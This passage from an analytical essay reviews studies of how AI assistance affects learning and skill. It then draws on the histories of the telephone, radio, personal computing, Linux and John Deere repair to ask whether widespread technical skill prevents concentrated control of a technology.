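The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper describes it as 17%. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* puts the averages at around 50% with AI and 65% without. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, although four people without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it finished. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group therefore learned less of a skill that programmers need to check AI-written code.

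Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
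| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People who asked the assistant only about concepts did as well as those with no AI, and took only a couple of minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything.

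Shen and Tamkin randomised who got the assistant but let participants choose how to use it, so the table is not good evidence for how people should use it. Programmers who are curious or quick to learn may ask more questions and also score higher however they use it. The 86% figure also comes from only two people.

The flat $150 payment and the instructions to finish as fast as possible also encouraged shortcuts, since participants gained nothing by understanding Trio. Many employees with deadlines face similar incentives, unlike people who have chosen to study programming. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted. On the other hand, participants used a chat assistant, and some spent several minutes thinking about what to type. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require much less of that thinking.

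The researchers also had trouble keeping the no-AI group from using AI. In the first two pilot studies, which recruited participants through a different site, 35% and then about 25% of that group used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. People paid to finish a task have an obvious motive to cheat, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't have managed alone, but it does suggest that telling people to practise without AI won't achieve much by itself.

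### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Shen and Tamkin studied people who were learning something new, but doctors who already have a skill might lose it through disuse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. If a loss of skill caused this fall, doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found one.

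A before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from anything else that changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the later detection rate was 25.3%, below what the same centres had achieved without AI a few months before. Since AI helps with detection in most trials, something besides lost skill was probably lowering the rates.

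Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how both groups perform without it. Until someone runs that test, the Polish result is only weak evidence that doctors' unaided performance has declined, though it is a good reason to check that performance regularly.

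### Tutors that hold back the answer

The best evidence that an AI tool's design affects learning comes from a randomised trial in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand high-school students practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, or with no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those given hints did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve how well students did on their own.

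Several newer trials have found gains in test scores. In one, Google tested Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in Gemini, on 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone for eight weeks. Google announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) gives the gain in maths as 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The students who started out strongest gained most. If that holds elsewhere, AI tutoring could make a population more capable but also more unequal.

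Reports often translate such gains into months of schooling, but these translations are best ignored because they are so inconsistent. The Context equates the Sierra Leone result with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Eedi, a company that sells maths software, reports a slightly larger gain of 0.30 standard deviations from a two-year trial, though it equates this with only about four months. An outside evaluator analysed Eedi's trial, which is one of the few to follow students for that long. But the software does more than AI tutoring, so the gain can't be credited to AI alone.

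The effects were much smaller in a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). Students used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions, and the schools had set the tutor to coach them without giving answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or by an estimated 0.14 for a student who took part actively all year. Khan Academy's founder has emphasised the larger number, while some press coverage reported low engagement and no learning gains, according to EdWorkingPapers. The gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice, so the AI may have added little to the exercises. Students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers, a problem Estonia faces on a national scale.

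How teachers fit an AI tutor into a lesson seems to matter. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested students a week after they had practised maths. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer tries. The most encouraging later scores came from students who had AI help and had to master each exercise before moving on, though those gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reports two other trials in which AI improved results as part of live, chat-based maths tutoring. In one, a human tutor reviewed the model's replies.

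The trials are evidence against the claim that AI inevitably weakens learning, but they mainly cover school maths, over weeks or months, in lessons where adults had chosen how the AI would behave. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can yet tell how AI is affecting skills across a population, because companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. Fan proposes linking those records to independent tests, with users' consent, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or marks.

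### Whether AI literacy improves judgement

Across several studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who did worse on tests of knowledge about AI were generally more willing to use it, even though they tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical. AI seemed more magical to them, particularly when it did things that seem to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. Willingness to use AI is related to, but different from, the better judgment of AI that governments hope will come from understanding it.

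The finding suggests that knowing about AI makes people harder to impress, which may help them resist a sales pitch. But people who use AI less don't necessarily judge it well, since turning down a reliable tool is also a misjudgment. The evidence is also mostly correlational, so it can't show that a course would change anyone's behaviour. Tully and colleagues also suggest to companies that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal. A model owner that runs literacy courses therefore has some reason to let AI keep seeming magical.

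Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) measured judgement more directly in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, in which 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but that pattern disappeared with AI, and people at every level tended to overestimate their scores.

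Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident and less accurate about how well they had done. This casts doubt on literacy training as a remedy, but the study relied on self-ratings, whereas Tully and colleagues used a test to measure literacy. Someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may overrate her exam answers for the same reason, in which case the correlation reflects her confidence more than her literacy. To find out whether training helps, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and test whether they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

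### Use, judging and building skill

Skill in using AI spreads without much help from governments. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) reports that 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had used AI for learning in early 2024, and that 47% of teachers had still never used it at work ten months later. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in a survey of AI Leap's own training programme had used it at work. But people often lose the abilities AI gives them when they lose access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost that ability when they no longer had the tool, and compared the effect to an exoskeleton.

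The ability to judge AI seems to depend heavily on knowing the subject. The nurses at Kaiser Permanente spotted a bad system because they knew nursing, and Shen and Tamkin's participants got better at finding errors by making and fixing them. If so, a maths tutor that holds back answers may improve a student's ability to check an AI's maths more than a lesson on how language models work would, though no trial has compared the two. Lessons about AI should still help people judge whose interests a chatbot's political advice serves, since knowing maths doesn't help with that.

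Building skill has hardly been studied. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers learned unfamiliar software with or without AI, comes closest, since running an open-weight model also means learning unfamiliar software. AI can now do much of that work. A small firm could ask a hosted model to install an open-weight one as a backup, and would then have a real alternative that none of its staff understood. The backup might work when the owner withdrew the hosted model, but if an update later broke it, the staff would have to find the fault themselves. In the experiment, the programmers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind the others in debugging.

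## What widespread technical skill did to the telephone and radio industries

Few AI users can run a model themselves, let alone train one, but many Americans could build their own equipment in the early days of telephone and radio. Around 1900, farmers put up and repaired their own telephone lines, and by 1910 schoolboys were making radio transmitters in their bedrooms. A few companies still came to dominate both industries, mostly because of law, money and the way networks grow.

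### Telephone lines made by farmers

The Bell company had a legal monopoly until the 1890s, because American courts read Alexander Graham Bell's patents so broadly that nobody else could lawfully make a telephone. Bell mostly served businesses in the larger towns. In 1895, rural areas had 63% of the American population but only 3% of Bell's subscribers (Mueller, *The Telephone War*, 1989).

Bell's patent on the receiver expired on 30 January 1894, and country people began to build their own telephone lines. Some ran a wire from the house to the nearest barbed-wire fence, which carried the call. *A brief history of barbed wire fence telephone networks* (Emerson, 2024) lists glass bottles, corn cobs and cow horns among the possible insulators. Others bought wire and set their own poles. An Iowan interviewed in Iowa PBS's *Telephone on the Farm* remembered farmers doing this and forming the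 "Harmonious Telephone Company". Ten households shared a line, and any of them could listen in.

A typical line joined 5 to 20 houses, according to Mueller. Magazines printed instructions, and each household looked after the poles on its own land. To call someone several lines away, a farmer needed people in several farmhouses to join the lines by hand, and one telephone employee complained that some of these people wouldn't connect neighbours they disliked. Farmers had to buy the telephones, but around fifty manufacturers outside Bell made telephone equipment, so no single supplier could stop them. The lines could last for decades. ND Studies' *Telephone* quotes a North Dakota woman whose neighbours started building theirs in 1905 and who took down the wire in October 1954.

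This skill gave farmers bargaining power. To call merchants in town, they had to connect to an exchange, the switchboard that joined subscribers' wires. They could choose Bell, its rival or neither, and if they disliked the charges, they sometimes disconnected and set up their own terminus in the same town. One Bell company offered to connect farmers for $2 a year if they built and maintained the line.

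### How Bell lost half the market

Farmers' lines didn't break Bell's monopoly by themselves. Mueller counts 774 commercial companies and only 84 subscriber-owned mutual companies among the systems that began between 1893 and 1897. In 1902 rural lines of all kinds had a little over 250,000 telephones, about a quarter as many as all the companies outside Bell. The people running perhaps half of the rural lines had no interest in competing with Bell.

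Doctors, shopkeepers and other local people started many of the commercial companies. There were tens of thousands of independent systems, according to the publisher's summary of Robert MacDougall's *The People's Network*, quoted in *Competition in Early Telephone Networks* (Klein, 2014). The commercial companies usually began in small towns that Bell had ignored, then moved into cities Bell served. Neither side would put through calls to the other, so a business that wanted to reach everyone needed two telephones.

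A commissioner of the FCC, the American communications regulator, gave Bell's market share as 95% in 1894 and 49% in 1907. *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies* (Gabel and Weiman, 1998) has it back up to 55% by 1914. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* gives figures for later years.

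| Year | Bell's own share of telephones | Share including independents connected to Bell |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 95% | – |
| 1907 | 49% | 63% |
| 1914 | 55% | 85% |
| 1921 | 64% | – |
| 1939 | 83% | – |

Customers benefited from the competition. By Gabel and Weiman's figures, the average yearly price of Bell's local service fell from over $70 in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. The number of telephones per thousand people grew by 23.7% a year between 1894 and 1907, compared with 9.7% a year in the decade before.

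The timing suggests that the patent mattered more than any change in skill. Manufacturers already knew how to make equipment for a small exchange, and running one took only modest expertise, but before 1894 doing either without Bell's permission was illegal. Bell then tried to prolong its monopoly until 1908 with a patent on a better transmitter. Court decisions against Bell had removed that threat by the end of 1898. If Bell had won, competitors would have had to use an obsolete kind of telephone, however skilled they were.

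### Why local lines weren't enough

Between 1907 and 1914, Bell's own share of all telephones rose by only 6 percentage points, but the share held by independents connected to Bell rose from 14% to 30%. These companies still owned their wires and switchboards, but they had come to rely on Bell for calls to places their own lines didn't reach.

Mueller argues that Bell won by offering connections to nearly everyone within 100 miles, because about 99% of calls were shorter than that. He doesn't credit Bell's success to the very long lines of AT&T, its parent company by then, although the independents couldn't match them. MacDougall (2011), in *Long Lines*, also thinks long-distance service mattered less as a business than as a justification for central control, including control over Bell's own regional companies.

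The independents had trouble connecting their local systems. One company used copper wire and its neighbour used iron, and they disagreed about prices and how long a call could last. Anyone who could build a good line could still get poor service on calls to places 150 miles away, because those calls depended on the companies in between.

In October 1907 AT&T's new president, Theodore Vail, made it easier for independent companies to connect to Bell by letting them keep telephones from other manufacturers. At the start of that year, 25% of the independent telephones in places without a competing Bell exchange were connected to Bell. By October 1909, 79% were.

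Suppose Bell and an independent company each have 1,000 telephones in a city. The independent also connects to 2,000 telephones in nearby villages, and Bell to 2,000 in other cities, so each network has 3,000 telephones. If the villages accept an offer to connect to Bell as well, Bell's network grows to 5,000 while the independent's stays at 3,000. Each village has a good reason to accept, because it gains 3,000 more telephones to call. But together the villages take away the independent's main advantage, and if it closes, they can connect only to Bell.

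An independent long-distance company in Ohio had tried to prevent this with contracts that bound local exchanges to it for 99 years. A court struck the contracts down as monopolistic, which helped the much larger Bell. Bell also halved some long-distance prices in Ohio. Its traffic there rose by 53% but its revenue fell by 12%, a loss Bell could bear more easily than its competitor could. The Ohio company's owner sold out, and the company ended up in the hands of the bankers J.P. Morgan & Co.

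Independents elsewhere also had money problems. Many had promised cities low prices without setting aside enough to replace worn-out equipment. They also found that the cost per subscriber rose as an exchange grew, because operators had to connect calls by hand among more lines. By 1906, companies in several large cities were asking to raise prices by 20% to 50%. Investors became more cautious after the financial panic of 1907, and many owners were glad to sell to Bell. In 1912 alone, Bell bought 136,000 telephones and sold about 43,000.

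Farmers had the same problem on a smaller scale. They could put up a telephone line themselves, but they still needed money to replace it. About a million fewer American farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920. The Depression presumably accounts for much of this decline, so it isn't a fair test of the farmers' workmanship.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

The US government threatened an antitrust case, and in December 1913 AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, settled the matter in a letter to the attorney general. AT&T agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competitors, and let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines.

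The terms for using those lines were poor. They covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and an independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents per call. Its customers could then call Bell's customers but not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the terms.

The limit on acquisitions slowed Bell for some years. The government relaxed it in 1914 and again in 1917, when it allowed Bell to buy a system if Bell sold the same number of telephones elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast points out that these swaps tended to leave each area with a single company. Congress ended the restriction in 1921, and federal regulators approved 271 of the next 274 requests to buy telephone companies.

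State regulators also kept out newcomers. The village of New Washington, Ohio, supported a new company that offered lower prices than the existing one. People there had the skill to compete and customers who wanted the service, but the state commission refused the company permission to build.

MacDougall and Mueller disagree about how much politics contributed to the defeat of the independent telephone companies. MacDougall's *The People's Telephone and the Internet Today*, an essay based on *The People's Network*, attributes it mainly to state and federal regulation. Mueller puts more weight on customers who were tired of paying for two telephones. In 1917, 63% of Kentucky voters approved a constitutional amendment that let competing telephone companies merge.

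Governments could have required the two networks to connect while leaving them under separate ownership, as Wisconsin's regulators did in some towns. But Gabel and Weiman conclude that connection weakened competition, because a company that could already reach its rival's customers had less reason to build lines to them or cut its prices. Many independents opposed compulsory connection for much the same reason. Compulsory connection might therefore have preserved more owners but not much of the competition that had made telephones cheaper.

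### Indiana, Ontario and Manitoba

The American Midwest and Canada probably differed much less in technical skill than in telephones per person. In 1905 Indiana had one telephone for every 12 people, while Ontario had one for every 90. MacDougall thinks the farmers were much alike and that local laws, patent suits and company strategy made the difference, though experts at the time concluded that Ontario's farmers didn't want telephones. Towns in the Midwest could license a competitor to Bell and often did, while most Canadian cities didn't welcome one. Wealth and settlement patterns may explain some of the gap, but it's very large for people with similar farms and tools.

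In 1907, Manitoba instead began building its own telephone system to compete with Bell, then bought Bell's system in the province, according to Mavor's *Government Telephones* (1916). This still left one dominant owner, but it was a government that voters could remove. Voters brought this about through elections, which didn't require them to be able to put up a telephone line.

Ordinary users influenced what telephones were used for, but the companies kept the profits and control of the network. Claude Fischer's *America Calling* studies three Californian communities. According to the synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, women used the telephone to keep up friendships and organise community life. The industry discouraged this at first and later promoted it.

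### Radios made from scrap

Radio opened up to amateurs because of a cheap component, not an expired patent. In 1906, inventors found that certain crystals could detect radio signals. A crystal cost very little and needed hardly any upkeep, and boys and young men built the rest of the set around it. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas, 1987) describes tuning coils wound on broken baseball bats, and transmitters made from car ignition coils and the brass balls off a bedstead. Shops weren't supposed to sell the tuning coil because it was part of a system the Marconi Company had patented, but people made their own. Headphones were too hard for most amateurs to make and too expensive to buy, so some began stealing telephones from public booths.

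In 1912 the *New York Times* estimated that the country had several hundred thousand active radio amateurs. They did not need a company's network, because two people with home-made sets could exchange messages in Morse code. No American law restricted their transmitters before late 1912, and according to the website United States Early Radio History, amateurs sometimes dominated the airwaves.

Radio stations can drown each other out. In 1907 a young amateur in New Jersey showed off to a reporter by jamming another operator's message until the operator gave way. Such interference was dangerous at sea. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, interference on the East Coast delayed the relaying of its distress call, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

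### From amateurs to national networks

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 that summer. Amateurs now needed a licence to transmit and had to stay off the main commercial and military wavelengths. According to W2PA, an amateur-radio site, they were limited to 1,000 watts and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which experts thought were mostly useless. Anyone could still listen without a licence. The Act also let the president close any station in wartime, and in 1917 the government shut the amateurs down until after the war.

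Amateurs returned to the air as entertainment broadcasting was beginning, and some started to play music and give talks. According to United States Early Radio History, the Department of Commerce prohibited amateur stations from broadcasting to the public from 1 December 1921, so anyone who wanted an audience needed a different kind of licence. The ban did not immediately concentrate broadcasting in a few hands. An online encyclopaedia article, *Radio Act of 1912*, counts more than 500 broadcasting stations by the end of 1922.

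A court later ruled that the department couldn't limit the number of licences or choose stations' frequencies. The Radio Act of 1927 gave both powers to a new Federal Radio Commission. By 1933 its decisions had left large and small stations relying heavily on commercial programmes from the national networks.

Networks also gave large broadcasters an advantage by spreading the cost of programmes. If an hour of music with a good orchestra costs $5,000, fifty stations sharing it would each pay $100 plus the cost of the connecting wires. The network could also offer an advertiser all fifty audiences at once. An amateur could build a transmitter as good as a small station's and still not afford the orchestra. Licensing and shared costs would have favoured large broadcasters even if every listener had known how to build a radio.

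In Britain, licensing led to a public broadcaster instead of commercial networks. The government licensed only the BBC in 1922 and made it a public corporation five years later. As in Manitoba, politics changed the owner but didn't spread ownership more widely.

The amateurs' skill still mattered. Marconi had planned to sell private messages to shipping companies and newspapers, and it was largely hobbyists who showed that people would listen at home for pleasure. Their cheap crystal sets also helped create the audience of the 1920s. By then most people needed only to tune a receiver, which is a use skill, while broadcasting required a licence.

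### What carries over to AI

A group of farmers could build a working telephone line from wire, poles and a few bought telephones. It was all they needed to call their neighbours, and they could repair it themselves. No comparable group of AI users can build a frontier model, and users who download an open-weight model still rely on a company to train the next one. Farmers could also choose among dozens of telephone makers, while most AI accelerators come from one firm.

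AI users are better placed in another respect. In the villages, each new connection to Bell made the remaining independents less useful. Open-weight models are less exposed to this problem, because a model on someone's laptop can translate a letter just as well if all her friends use ChatGPT. But keeping up with the frontier takes the scale of funding that the city independents ran short of.

Governments can regulate access to AI as they did access to the airwaves, although one of the better reasons for radio licences doesn't apply, because two people running models don't interfere with each other. Enforcing rules on individual users would also be harder, because a downloaded model can run unnoticed, whereas a transmitter can be located whenever it is used. It would be much easier to control the companies that train and host models, as the American government did in June 2026. Such rules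 could restrict who may supply AI while leaving people free to use it, much as the 1912 Act left them free to listen to radio.

The farmers' bargaining power may be the most useful precedent. They got cheap connections because they had their own line and two networks wanted their business. A firm with a tested open-weight model has something similar to fall back on, but whether it gets good terms from a model owner also depends on how many other owners are competing for its business. The farmers had no control over the number of competing networks.

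## What mass computer skill did to concentration in software and on the web

The farmers and schoolboys who built telephone lines and radios mostly taught themselves or each other. In the 1980s Britain tried to teach computing to the whole country, using television courses and a computer made to go with them. A 1978 documentary, *Now the Chips are Down*, had alarmed politicians by warning what microchips would do to semi-skilled jobs. According to the BBC's *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, the broadcaster wanted people to learn to control computers and not feel dominated by them.

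### Britain's computer literacy project

The BBC ran the project in various forms from 1982 to 1989. Individual programmes drew up to 2 million viewers. About 160,000 people took a course called 30 Hour Basic, and 2.6% dropped out, a remarkably low rate for distance learning. BASIC was a simple programming language that came with the BBC Micro, the computer that Acorn, a small Cambridge company, made for the project. Anyone who switched on a BBC Micro could type in a short program straight away, so learning to use the machine often meant learning to build things with it.

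Over 85% of primary schools and 65% of secondary schools chose the BBC Micro under a government scheme to put computers in classrooms. The BBC gives worldwide sales of over 2 million by 1983, though that figure probably includes later sales.

The project helped people find careers and start companies. Two Cambridge students, David Braben and Ian Bell, wrote the space-trading game *Elite* for the BBC Micro in 1984, and Braben later founded a games company. Acorn's engineers designed a new processor, and in 1990 Acorn, Apple and the chipmaker VLSI set up a separate company, ARM, to develop it. Nearly every smartphone now has a processor based on ARM's designs. ARM exists more because of a few exceptional engineers than because of millions of viewers, but sales of the BBC Micro helped pay for the engineers' work.

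Britain had much less success with operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. Acorn ran short of money, and the Italian company Olivetti took control of it in 1985. Retro-Kit's *BBC Computer Literacy Project* describes how Acorn's later machines had to compete with cheaper clones of IBM's personal computer, most of which ran Microsoft's operating systems. In 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found that the platforms of two other American companies, Apple and Google, ran on 90% to 100% of the country's mobile devices. Many of those devices contain ARM's British chip designs, but ARM has no say in which apps they can run.

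Nobody had promised that the project would produce a British rival to Microsoft, so this doesn't mean it failed. Britain was also a small part of a world market. Even if every British adult had learned to program, an office in Leeds would still have wanted a computer that could open files from an office in Chicago.

The programming habit faded too. Nesta's *The legacy of BBC Micro* credits the project with lasting benefits to British high-tech industry, but it also reports concern a generation later about a lack of creative computing. The founders of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for learners, wanted to revive the 1980s coding boom and get more and better applicants for computing at Cambridge, according to Raspberry Pi magazine's *BBC Computer Literacy archive*.

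### Why rivals couldn't displace Windows

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, and the court examined in detail how the company came to own the operating system on most personal computers. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson set out what he thought the evidence proved in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* of November 1999. His legal conclusions, reproduced in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*, put Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers above 95% worldwide. Even with Apple's computers included, the share would have been well above 80%. A 95% share gives a concentration index of at least 9,025 (95²), equivalent to a market of about 1.1 equal-sized firms.

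Jackson called the main obstacle to competitors the "applications barrier to entry". People choose an operating system for the programs it runs, and developers write programs for the system most people have. A program costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, so developers need many customers to recover their costs.

Suppose Windows has 95 million users and a rival has 5 million. Making a program work on either system costs $500,000, and each copy sold brings in $20. A word processor that 10% of users buy brings in $190 million on Windows and $10 million on the rival, so its developer sells both versions. A program for dentists that 0.1% of users buy brings in $1.9 million on Windows but only $100,000 on the rival, so its developer ignores the rival. Dentists then have to buy Windows, which makes the rival slightly smaller and the next specialist program less likely to appear on it.

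Users' familiarity with Windows strengthened the barrier to rival operating systems. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that companies wanted an operating system that new employees would already know. Offices had chosen QWERTY typewriters for the same reason, but any manufacturer could sell one, whereas only Microsoft could sell Windows. Programmers who knew Windows well strengthened the barrier further by writing more programs for Windows. On this reasoning, teaching twice as many people to use Windows might have strengthened Microsoft's position.

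IBM tried to overcome the barrier with OS/2 Warp, an operating system it introduced in late 1994, and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers. At its peak OS/2 had 10% of the market and about 2,500 programs, while Windows had more than 70,000. IBM eventually concluded that it couldn't compete effectively with Windows 95.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed Jackson's argument that a newcomer would need anything like 70,000 programs. The objection is reasonable, because hardly anyone uses more than a few dozen. But dentists and architects need different programs, and an employer supporting both will usually prefer the system that runs everything. In 2001 an appeals court threw out Jackson's order to split Microsoft in two but upheld his finding that the company had illegally protected its monopoly.

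The case was mainly about Netscape's web browser. Microsoft feared that developers would write programs to run in a browser on any operating system, which would make Windows less important. Netscape lost to Microsoft, but the fear was justified. People now read email, do their banking and write documents in browsers, and dentists can buy software that works on a Mac. Developers weakened the barrier far more by moving their skills to the web than users did by getting better at Windows.

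### Publishing on the web

Radio amateurs had needed a licence to reach an audience, but anyone who learned to make a web page could publish it to the world for very little money. In *The Internet Trap* (2018), Matthew Hindman, a media scholar at George Washington University, examines why a few companies still ended up with so much of the audience.

Newcomers to local news no longer needed a printing press, which should have helped them, but Hindman found few. He used 2010 data on the browsing of about 250,000 people to look for local news sites in the 100 largest American media markets. Of the 1,074 sites he found, only 17 were new ventures unconnected to a newspaper or broadcaster. In a typical market, all the local news sites together received less than 0.5% of page views. The data probably missed sites with only a few dozen readers, but including them would hardly change where most people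 spent their time.

Hindman's explanation is that small differences in what he calls stickiness, a site's ability to attract visitors and bring them back, compound over time. Suppose two sites each start with 10,000 visitors a week, and one grows by 1% a week while the other doesn't grow. After three years, the growing site has about 47,000 visitors a week and can spend more on improvements, which help it grow further. Hindman's daily records of the 300 biggest American sites from 2005 to 2008 also show that larger sites had much more stable audiences than smaller ones.

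Large companies can detect improvements that small ones would miss. Google found in experiments that slowing its search results by 0.4 seconds made people search about 0.6% less. A blogger with 1,000 visits a day would lose six to an effect that size, but her daily visits would vary by about 30 through chance alone. Even if nothing else changed, she would need over half a year of data at each speed to be reasonably sure of the difference. Google has enough users to detect the effect quickly and enough money to build faster data centres.

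Users also get quicker at a site with practice, which gives them a small reason to stay even if a competitor is slightly better. This hasn't always kept the leading site in place. MySpace lost its huge audience to Facebook, which a Harvard student had started. But Facebook then became the dominant owner, so users got a better site without gaining more control over it.

Wikipedia is a better counter-example. Volunteers write it, a charity runs it, and it is one of the most visited sites in the world. Attention has concentrated there too, but anyone can copy its articles and start a competing encyclopaedia, so the charity has much less power over its contributors than Facebook has over its users.

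### What Linux's volunteers kept

Linux, the core of a free operating system, is the strongest evidence that skilled people can keep an owner from controlling a technology. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version in 1991, and programmers around the world began improving it over the internet. Since 1992 its licence has let anyone use, change and pass on the code. People who distribute a modified version have to make its code available on the same terms. Even Torvalds couldn't withdraw the copies other people already have.

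In 1999, Jackson didn't think Linux disproved the applications barrier. Linux had between 10 and 15 million users, but most ran it on servers, and few software companies were making programs for its desktop version. Linux never displaced Windows on office computers, but it succeeded nearly everywhere else. It has run on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017, and most cloud servers use it. Google built Android, the most widely used phone operating system, on Linux.

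Linux has given customers some bargaining power even with Microsoft. When Munich's city government considered switching to Linux in 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, visited the mayor and the company cut its price. Munich chose Linux anyway and moved about 15,000 computers to it, though in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. The city's threat to leave Microsoft was credible because a free alternative existed and the city could find people to run it.

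Users can also escape a Linux supplier that changes its terms. In December 2020 Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, announced that it would end support for CentOS 8, a free operating system based on Linux, more than seven years early. Programmers used the public code to release two close replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, the following year. Most users could move to either without rewriting their programs. Users who had never read the code were as well protected as experts, because other people had the skill and the legal right to make a substitute.

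The licence gave volunteers much less control over what companies did with Linux. It requires people to share their changes only when they distribute the software, so a cloud company can run a modified version on its own servers without publishing the changes. Customers can take Linux to another supplier, but they may have built their systems around the cloud company's own database and security services, which are harder to replace. Three companies still dominate the cloud market, even though the underlying software is free.

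Google kept control of Android through its own apps. Anyone can use Android's basic code, but phone makers need Google's permission to include its app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because makers that wanted Google's apps had to agree not to sell phones running unapproved versions of Android. An EU court largely upheld the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine slightly.

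In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying the Chinese phone maker Huawei, and Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei still had the free Android code, but customers outside China didn't want phones without Google's app store and maps, and its sales there fell sharply. Later restrictions on chips also hurt Huawei, so the missing apps can't explain all of the fall. Huawei had thousands of engineers and developed its own operating system, which has been successful mainly in China.

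Companies have also taken on more of the work on Linux itself. By 2017, developers known to be unpaid made only about 8% of the changes to it, according to the Linux Foundation, which supports the project. Something similar has happened with llama.cpp. This shift gave many programmers well-paid jobs, but their employers now have more influence over which features get built.

Governments can also affect who takes part. In October 2024, because of sanctions, the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the code. They could still copy and change Linux, but they lost their official role in deciding what went into it. They lost much less than Anthropic's foreign employees did under the US order of June 2026.

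### Farmers and John Deere

American farmers have long repaired their own machines, since a crop can't wait for a mechanic at harvest time. But small computers control many of the functions of modern tractors and combine harvesters. A farmer may be able to identify and replace a failed part, but the new part may not work until someone connects the machine to the right software.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and five states accused Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, of keeping its full repair software from farmers. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Deere had the only tool that could do every repair and supplied it only to authorised dealers, who therefore had 100% of the market for repairs that required it. Deere sold customers a more limited version. The complaint quotes an employee who expected nearly everyone to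 find it too expensive, "but then we can’t be accused of not making it available".

The farmers couldn't easily respond by changing brands, since a large tractor or combine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can last 20 years. More skill wouldn't have helped either. Suppose a farmer can replace a faulty sensor for $200 but has to pay a dealer $800 to make the tractor recognise it. If she becomes twice as quick at fitting sensors, she still has to pay the $800. (These prices are invented.)

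Deere disputed the accusations in *Deere & Company Responds to Complaint from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), saying the lawsuit ignored the company's long-standing commitment to customers who do their own repairs. The two sides settled on 8 July 2026, before the court had decided the case.

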